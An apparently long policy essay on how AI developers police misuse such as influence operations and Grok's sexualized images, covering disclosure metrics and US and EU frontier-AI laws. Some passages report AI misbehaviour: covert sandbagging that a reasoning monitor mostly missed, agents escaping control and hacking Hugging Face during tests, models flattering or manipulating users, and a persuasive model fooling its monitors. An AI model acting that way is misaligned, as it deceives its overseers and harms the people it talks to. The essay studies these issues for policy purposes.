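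OpenAI has occasionally given a running total of malicious networks. At the time of an earlier threat report, Parameter, a technology news site, put the total at more than 40 since 2024. This includes surveillance and cybercrime as well as influence operations. A running total can only go up, so it doesn't measure how well the policing is going.

| What a reader might want to know | Astra system card | June threat report |
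|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | Scores for the Tracked Categories | No |
| How often do safeguards fail? | Rates from tests before release | No |
| Who has misused a model, and how? | Little | Detailed accounts of chosen cases |
| How far did the material spread? | No | A rating on the Breakout Scale |
| Can outsiders check the findings? | Partly, where tests are public or outsiders ran them | Often, from posts, websites and articles |
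| When does the information come out? | At release | Months after the activity |

The two documents have different purposes, so neither could replace the other. For cybersecurity, the public can read both kinds, because OpenAI's threat reports also cover phishing and malware. Readers can compare what a model did in hacking tests with what criminals have tried to do with it. For political manipulation, they can read about cases of misuse but have no test scores.

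### How independent reviewers rate disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions score AI companies from 0 to 100 in their Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score in 2025 was 40, well below the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about how people use their main models and with what effects. Enforcement figures would supply some of the missing information on use and effects.

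The overall score is only a rough guide to enforcement, since a company can lose points over training data while being open about its bans. The researchers suggest that the largest developers get middling scores because they do enough to avoid embarrassment but have little incentive to lead. If so, a company is unlikely to be the first to publish a detection rate that might make it look bad.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the newest independent grades in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026.

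| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

All three companies got their best grade for information sharing. The Future of Life Institute also ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its work with various outside testers, which are the strengths of the Astra card. But the grade for information sharing combines ten indicators, so it can hide large gaps. Google DeepMind publishes results on manipulation and OpenAI currently doesn't, yet both received a B-.

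A separate grade for enforcement would be more useful. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, comes closer to this. Its review of 13 developers assesses the reporting of incidents and policy violations as one of four practices, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The reviewers went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, which suggests that the information is scattered.

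### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good reason to hide how they detect influence operations. Operators who learned that a particular phrase or login pattern had exposed them would change it. Each threat report reveals a little about these detection methods. A developer may accept that risk when a warning helps other platforms, but publishing its detection rules would be foolish.

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to biology. It keeps its detailed attack scenarios private because they might help an attacker, but it shared them with selected outside experts for feedback. A company can therefore keep its methods from the public and still let outsiders examine them.

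OpenAI does report in the Astra card how well its misuse monitors did on difficult biology and hacking cases, without revealing everything the monitors look for. It also reported that when researchers told Astra to answer dangerous-knowledge questions wrongly on purpose and hide this, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming.

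If OpenAI can publish a number like that, secrecy alone doesn't explain why it gives no detection rate for influence operations. A better explanation is that the rate is hard to calculate. In a test, researchers know which cases the monitor should catch, but nobody has a full list of the influence operations that use ChatGPT. That is a reason to publish an estimate and state its limits, and OpenAI could publish simpler figures in the meantime.

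### Figures that would not help offenders

The easiest figure to publish is the number of accounts banned for each type of violation. Anthropic has already published totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals, so such counts are feasible. A breakdown would show how much of a developer's enforcement concerns political manipulation and how much concerns, say, spam. The count would be a poor measure of success, though. If it doubled, there might be more abuse or better detection, or a single operator might have opened a thousand accounts. Publishing the number of separate operations as well would rule out the last possibility.

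The median time to detection would be a better measure of how well a developer enforces its policy. To calculate it, the developer would search its logs for the first forbidden use in each operation and count the days until the ban. Suppose it caught five operations after 10, 20, 40, 200 and 450 days. The median is 40 days, but the average is 144 because two operations took much longer to catch. The developer should therefore publish the slowest cases too, since a campaign that lasts more than a year can do the most damage.

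This figure can also mislead because it excludes operations that nobody has caught. A developer that finally finds several old ones will appear to have become slower. Readers would need to know how many operations the figure covers and when each began.

Of these figures, the time to detection is most likely to help an offender. An operator who knew that the median was 40 days might replace his accounts every month. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing one figure a year for all influence operations together. Operators already know how long their own accounts lasted, so they would learn little from the combined figure.

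Successful appeals indicate how often a developer bans accounts by mistake. If it bans 10,000 accounts, receives 500 appeals and grants 100 of them, it has admitted that 1% of its bans were wrong. The true share may be higher, because some innocent people never appeal. The error rate matters particularly for OpenAI, whose broad ban on campaigning could catch ordinary volunteers. Publishing the figure would not help influence operators avoid detection.

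An outside audit could give the closest estimate of the real detection rate. The auditors would open test accounts, imitate known influence operations without publishing anything, and count how many of the accounts the developer found. If it found 60 out of 100, the true rate for operations of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. The auditors could publish the rate and keep the tactics confidential. They would have to imitate careful operators as well as careless ones, because testing only easy cases would overstate the rate. OpenAI already does something similar with jailbreaks by telling outside testers which layer of its safeguards blocked an attack.

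## Which promises can be enforced, and by whom?

Developers wrote their frontier safety frameworks, usage policies and behavior specifications voluntarily, and for years no law specifically required them to keep those promises. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that make parts of the frameworks binding, but only the European rules clearly cover manipulation.

| | California | New York | European Union |
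|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act and its Code of Practice |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Does it cover manipulation? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
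| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### California's duty to follow a framework

California's act, SB 53, applies most strictly to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a frontier safety framework and "comply with" it. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and may weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

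The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
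- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition doesn't list manipulation. If someone used a model to inflame an election and the resulting riots killed hundreds of people, the case would fall outside the definition unless the model had also done one of the listed things. The closest match on the list is theft by false pretense. An investment fraud that took more than $1 billion might qualify, but only if the model ran it without human supervision and a court accepted that thousands of conversations were one incident.

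OpenAI has nevertheless included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it designates as its framework under the California act. The state could try to penalize OpenAI for breaking the document's promise not to deploy a model whose manipulation risk is unacceptable, because the act punishes a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. But OpenAI could argue that the passages on manipulation don't count, since the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk. Even if the state won that argument, it would have to prove that a risk was unacceptable, and the document gives no standard for that.

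The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim about a model's power to persuade voters would not normally break this rule. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves critical safety incidents. This may exclude investigators who look for influence operations, though other state law protects employees who report lawbreaking.

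The act covers usage policies only through a disclosure rule. With each new model, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes any general restrictions on how people may use the model. The act doesn't require the developer to look for violators.

### What counts as an incident in California

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition does not cover influence operations, regardless of how many people they reach.

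The public won't see the reports, because the act exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The definition proved too narrow even for hacking. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no disclosure rule in the act applied, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). OpenAI itself revealed the attack, and a month later it asked California to extend the act to models in training or evaluation. Late amendments to the bill had limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The proposed extension concerns models that bypass a third party's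 security and compromise its confidential information, so it wouldn't cover manipulation either.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

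The act's defenders see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes companies designing their own risk management and government bodies checking their claims. The checking requires expertise, and the report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The state has since set standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An audit of compliance with the 2025 act still wouldn't reveal much about persuasion, because the act doesn't require companies to promise anything about it.

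### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature narrow it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, align the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, so New York's act probably leaves out manipulation, as California's does.

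New York will differ more in how it enforces the rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act and can write detailed regulations. The office and the state's attorney general will each enforce some of the duties, according to Davis Polk. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, but the final act doesn't require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

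A regulator with rulemaking power could ask for more detail than California's act requires. But it can't easily add a risk that the legislature left out, so the new office is unlikely to create a persuasion threshold by itself.

### Europe's requirement for a manipulation threshold

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this another way.

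The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to address four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the chapter defines as strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. It emphasizes multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

OpenAI gives only coordinated campaigns as examples of harmful manipulation, but the Code's definition more clearly includes a chatbot that manipulates its own users one at a time. Monitoring for fake accounts would do little about that kind of manipulation, but an experiment with human participants might reveal it before release.

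Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to judge whether each of the four named risks is acceptable using measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and signatories may add other factors, such as the model's tendency to misbehave. They may use criteria other than tiers only for risks that the Code doesn't name. Because manipulation is a named risk, the Code requires capability tiers for it, in effect a threshold of the kind OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared.

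OpenAI's published document doesn't meet this requirement on its own, because its entry on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits the risk better. That may be right about influence operations, but Measure 4.1 allows monitoring only as a supplement to the tiers. The field's immaturity isn't grounds for an exception either. Google DeepMind has published a level for manipulation, but it keeps the alert threshold private, so the level may not be measurable enough for the Code.

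OpenAI could still comply if its full framework, which it hasn't published but must give to the AI Office, contains tiers. European officials would then know what OpenAI would regard as too manipulative, but the public wouldn't.

### Reports, incidents and fines in Europe

Under the Code, a developer must also give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a new model on the European market, or shortly afterwards if it supplies an interim report on time. The report contains the results of the developer's risk assessments and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For OpenAI, the responsible company is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

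OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It also makes an exception for models that it considers similarly safe or safer. OpenAI can't know whether a model's persuasion capabilities have changed unless it tests them.

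The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Developers have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A manipulated election might count as such a breach, but an influence operation that hardly anyone noticed almost certainly wouldn't. The developer would also have to link the harm to its model, which is difficult when the harm is a change of opinion.

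The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a developer, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Of the three sets of rules, only Europe's could therefore let an authority take a model off the market for being too manipulative. The Commission can't fine a company merely for departing from the Code. It would have to establish a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to assess a systemic risk properly.

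A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, regardless of a model's capabilities. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, above the law's threshold of 45 million. But the duties begin only four months after the Commission designates a service, and in late 2025 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. If it designated only the search function, it would be unclear whether the duties covered an ordinary conversation about a candidate.

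### When a developer breaks its own rules

A usage policy is part of a contract, but most of the promises in it come from the customer. OpenAI doesn't promise voters that it will catch a customer who breaks the ban on campaigning, and a voter whom that customer deceives has no contract with OpenAI. A customer who received a manipulative answer would probably also struggle to sue over a breach of the Model Spec, since OpenAI publishes it as a description of intended behavior rather than a warranty.

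Consumer protection law is more promising because it forbids companies to deceive the public about their products, even when no AI law applies. Suppose OpenAI announced that it investigated every suspected influence operation but had dissolved the team that did so. A state could sue over that statement without defining manipulation or measuring how persuasive the model was. It would be harder to sue over a rule that a model sometimes broke, because OpenAI openly admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec.

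The most enforceable passages are therefore those about what the company itself does. For example, an internal document could show that OpenAI had broken its promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. The statement "We want our models to respect human autonomy" would be much harder to prove false.

Plaintiffs have already used a behavior specification against the developer that wrote it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence and other wrongs. They argued that OpenAI's Model Spec gave the model contradictory instructions, telling it to refuse help with self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify their intent. A usage policy, however, can help a developer shift responsibility to the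 user. In its answer that November, OpenAI said that Adam had violated its terms, which forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The parents used the Spec mainly as evidence of what OpenAI had designed and what it knew, and they didn't have to show that OpenAI had promised them anything. A negligence claim over political manipulation would be much weaker, because the plaintiff has to prove an injury and its cause. A court can recognize a death as an injury, but a voter who changed his mind after reading a false article would struggle to show that he had suffered a loss or that a particular model had caused it.

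Florida has used OpenAI's public statements in a similar way. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls and disputes it in the first numbered paragraph with "Not so." The state accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of breaking product liability law, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). PPC Land describes the contrast between OpenAI's safety messages and the harms Florida alleges as central to the complaint.

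Such suits can also give developers a reason to be vague. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to order changes in their practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly. After reading it, a lawyer might advise a company to publish fewer warnings and less precise rules, though a law that requires publication makes that advice harder to follow.

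### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

When the law makes a safety framework binding, a developer that departs from its framework can be accused of breaking the law, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's new act by releasing the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that these safeguards protect against the model itself behaving deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

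OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It argued that a High cyber rating requires these extra safeguards only when the model can also work independently for long periods, which it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report published with the model.

California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to misleading statements, so a developer can't use it to excuse a failure to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what an ambiguous framework requires. Deferring to the developer's interpretation would reward unclear writing, while interpreting ambiguity against the developer, as courts often do with contracts, would give developers a reason to write more precisely.

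No penalty over the release is publicly known. But the Midas Project could cite a published threshold that OpenAI said the model had reached, and a law that required OpenAI to do what it had promised at that threshold. If OpenAI had instead released a model that wrote propaganda aimed at particular age groups, in breach of the Model Spec, the Midas Project could still have complained but could not have cited the same legal duty.

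OpenAI has since put forward the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the act, and it says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI might argue that breaching only the Preparedness Framework no longer violates the act. The state could reply that the act defines a framework by its function, and that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices.

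### California's suit of November 2026

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on laws older and broader than the 2025 AI act. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, but not the AI act. The state could still try to use a breach of that act as an "unlawful" practice, but it can argue that OpenAI misled people without showing such a breach.

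Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but left out safeguards, missed signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". On this theory, a company's policy can matter even when no law requires it to have one, because breaking the policy helps show that its assurances were misleading.

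The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. It concerns interference with rights that many people share, and the state argues that everyone with an internet-connected computer suffers the consequences of OpenAI's unsafe tests. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply wouldn't by itself refute the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

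According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, a defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe the $1 million that the AI act allows for a single violation. But a court could count each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation, and the orders could change how OpenAI tests its models.

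The suit also illustrates the extent and limits of a state's legal power to obtain information. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta nevertheless accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California could use the Unfair Competition Law in the same way if OpenAI lied about its work against influence operations, since that law isn't limited to catastrophes. The state would first need some sign that something was wrong. In July, Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, but people who have changed their minds after talking with a chatbot are less likely to know they have anything to report.

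## When is policing misuse an adequate substitute?

Outside Europe, the new AI laws mostly don't cover manipulation, so protection against it depends heavily on developers finding and banning the people responsible. Some researchers think defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, whatever the law requires.

### The case for policing

The same text can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it. To reliably prevent a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to prevent it from writing any emails.

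They make the same point about disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, an operator could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had about 50 times the impact of false content. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators did much the same thing when they built their comic strip on real reporting about electricity prices.

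Investigators have more information than a model does, because they can read hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone, and can treat a campaign that has already appeared on social media as evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider it far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model, and add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Policing also lets honest speechwriters and teachers use the model's full capabilities, which a delayed release would withhold from everyone.

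In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) consider what a society can do about a capability that has already spread. It can make harmful use harder, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the consequences. For election manipulation, their examples include criminalizing interference, labeling the origin of content and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. They expect such measures to become more important as training gets cheaper and more developers can build a given capability.

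Bernardi and colleagues treat enforcing terms of service, like staged release, as a way of controlling who gets a capability, and they expect all such controls to weaken as models spread. OpenAI can cite this work to support labeling AI-made content, but not to justify preferring account bans to capability thresholds.

### Replies to the argument

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of how they are used.

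They also want developers to keep testing, but for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. For disinformation, they would have testers build a bot that can hold a persuasive political conversation over a long period, which is close to the ability OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025. They would put outsiders in charge of such tests because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look.

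Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument from context to biological weapons, since most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary biology. Anyone who rejects a persuasion threshold on this ground, including OpenAI, should be uneasy about the biology threshold too. But a capability test helps estimate how much more harm malicious users could do with the new model, which doesn't require identifying them, so researchers can measure persuasive ability without knowing who will send which message.

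The case for policing is weakest on evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that nobody had reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little, and there is still no published detection rate for influence operations. Society's defenses are also weak. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they again preferred building resilience to restricting releases, partly because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, but they conceded that government efforts to build resilience had been "underwhelming". A developer that leaves persuasion to society is therefore relying on defenses that governments have largely not funded.

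### How much harm can bans prevent?

A simple calculation shows what policing depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. An influence operation does an amount of harm *h* each day. With probability *p*, the developer catches it after *D* days and stops it. Otherwise it runs for *L* days. The expected harm is:

*h* [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*L*]

If *p* is 0.6, *D* is 60 and *L* is 365, the expected harm is 36 + 146 = 182 days' worth. Without policing it would be 365, so policing prevents about half. In general, the share of harm prevented is *p*(1 − *D*/*L*).

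| Chance of catching the operation | Days until the ban | Expected days of harm | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 182 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 152 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 146 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 273.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 90.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 216.5 | 41% |

In the first row, the operations the developer misses account for 146 of the 182 days. Faster bans therefore help only a little, and even instant bans could prevent at most 60% of the harm. But very slow bans can offset the benefit of a high detection rate. A developer that catches 90% of operations after 200 days prevents less harm than one that catches 60% after two months.

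The formula assumes that an operation does equal harm every day. If it starts with no audience and its daily harm grows steadily, a ban after 60 days prevents 58% of the expected harm instead of 50%, because daily harm would have been highest after the ban. If it does nearly all its harm on the first day, the ban prevents almost none. The formula also leaves out deterrence, and including it would make policing look better.

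Operators can also move to another model. If half of the banned operators immediately switch to a model that serves them equally well, policing prevents 25% of the harm instead of 50%. A threshold has the same weakness. Suppose the safeguards it requires would keep 80% of operators from using a dangerous capability. If half of the blocked operators can get it elsewhere, the safeguards prevent 40% of the harm.

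The share of banned operators who have an alternative usually depends on the ability they need. Almost any model can write comments about electricity bills, including one that runs on the operator's own computer, so operators banned for that kind of work can switch models immediately. If only the newest model reaches a new level of persuasiveness, banned operators have no substitute until another developer catches up. A threshold is therefore most useful in the first months after an ability appears.

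### Four conditions

Policing can be an adequate substitute for a threshold if it meets four conditions, which follow from the calculation:

- **The harm is slow or reversible.** The developer needs time to act before most of the damage is done, or somebody has to be able to undo it afterwards.
- **The developer can see the use.** It can't catch people who run a model privately, or who do the telling part of their work elsewhere.
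- **There is a user to ban.** Losing the account also has to cost that person something, which it doesn't if an equally good model is available.
- **Outsiders can check the detection rate.** A developer that caught 30 of 50 operations could publish the same threat reports as one that caught 30 of 300.

The influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed meet the first condition fairly well, since most reached few people. They don't meet the last condition, and they meet the second and third only in part because some operators work out of sight and others come back after a ban.

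### Grok and the images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect since January 2025, forbade sexualizing children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The penalty was action against the user's account, up to termination.

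Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that images of minors in minimal clothing apparently violated this policy. The rule for adults was less clear, because a picture of a woman in a bikini might not count as pornographic. The company, now named SpaceXSI, closed that gap in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which has been in force since August and expressly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons".

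Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, checked a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children.

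The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The nonprofit also counted people in swimwear as sexualized, and neither total separates out people who had not consented. The scale is still clear, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the nonprofit's estimate at about 190 sexualized images a minute.

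| Date in January 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| By 3 January | Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" and promises an urgent fix |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 14 January | xAI announces a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users on X |

The first message appears in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). Limiting the tool to paying users greatly reduced the number of images, but those users could still undress people in images, as Futurism (2026) noted. xAI blocked Grok from making sexualized images of real people two weeks after the surge began, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual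 images in private.

According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson had also told reporters that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. But a user who wanted one humiliating picture of a colleague got it, and everyone else on X could see it, before anyone could review his account. X could not retrieve copies of the picture even if it took the original down. Bans could at most have deterred some users and stopped the most prolific ones.

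The abuse was unusually visible. By 5 January, the research group AI Forensics had analyzed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). That visibility did not make up for how quickly the harm happened. Outsiders also had trouble checking how X handled the wider problem of sexualized images. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked research by his organization, AlgorithmWatch.

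A threshold like OpenAI's would not have helped either, since the harm falls far outside its definition of severe harm and altering a photograph is a common ability. xAI needed a rule that it would not launch the feature until Grok reliably refused such requests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with such a rule. They note that a model can't detect whether the person in a picture has consented, but they think a blanket refusal to make nudes is worthwhile because it inconveniences honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would. Persuasive writing is more like email in this respect, so a developer can't simply block it.

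Regulators were slower than the company. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and was still deciding in October whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites Reuters' finding that Grok still sexualized people even when users said those people had not consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

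### Manipulation without a malicious user

Policing is designed for cases where somebody is misusing the model. But a model could also manipulate people because its training rewarded behavior that pleased or influenced them, or because it had aims of its own. In either case the user is the victim, so banning the user would not fix the problem.

Published analyses that favor policing or adaptation mostly set this case aside. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to other failures. Bernardi and colleagues note that when people lose control of an AI system, there may not be a "user". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, favors adaptation as a response to misuse but is much less confident that it would work against risks from the models themselves. She writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that societies have long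 experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than people.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers deception by a model in its loss of control category, where the second tier describes a model that can reliably evade monitoring, even monitoring of its reasoning. A chatbot that gradually shifted its users' opinions without anyone intending it would not fit neatly in that category or among the coordinated campaigns that OpenAI lists as harmful manipulation.

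A developer can still monitor such a model, but must look for patterns in its replies, and the remedy is to retrain or withdraw it. OpenAI did this within days when GPT-4o began to flatter people, because flattery is easy to notice. A subtler influence could last much longer. In another invented example, if a chatbot with 500 million weekly users pushed one in a thousand of them toward a bad decision, it would affect half a million people a week.

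Monitoring would also become less reliable as models became more persuasive. Mowshowitz suggests that a highly persuasive model might convince people and other AI systems, which developers often use as monitors, that it was harmless. Tests before release have an advantage because researchers can choose the setting and compare the model with a control group. Google DeepMind has made a start by counting the manipulative tactics that a model uses without being asked to.

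### Thresholds that trigger monitoring

Developers can combine capability thresholds with policing misuse. OpenAI's biology threshold already requires safeguards that can include monitoring and account bans, and a persuasion threshold could work the same way. A developer would test how well each major model persuades people. If a model scored above a published level, the developer would have to show that it could catch a larger share of misuse before releasing the model.

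Under the earlier formula, if a new model doubled the daily harm of each operation, a developer that caught 60% of operations after 60 days would have to catch about 90% of them, just as quickly, to keep the expected harm the same. Faster bans alone would not be enough, because even instant bans at the old detection rate would leave 60% more harm than before. The developer might have to search for patterns across accounts, verify the identity of heavy users or let outside auditors run test operations. Such measures intrude on ordinary users' political conversations, which is a reason to require them only for models that reach the threshold.

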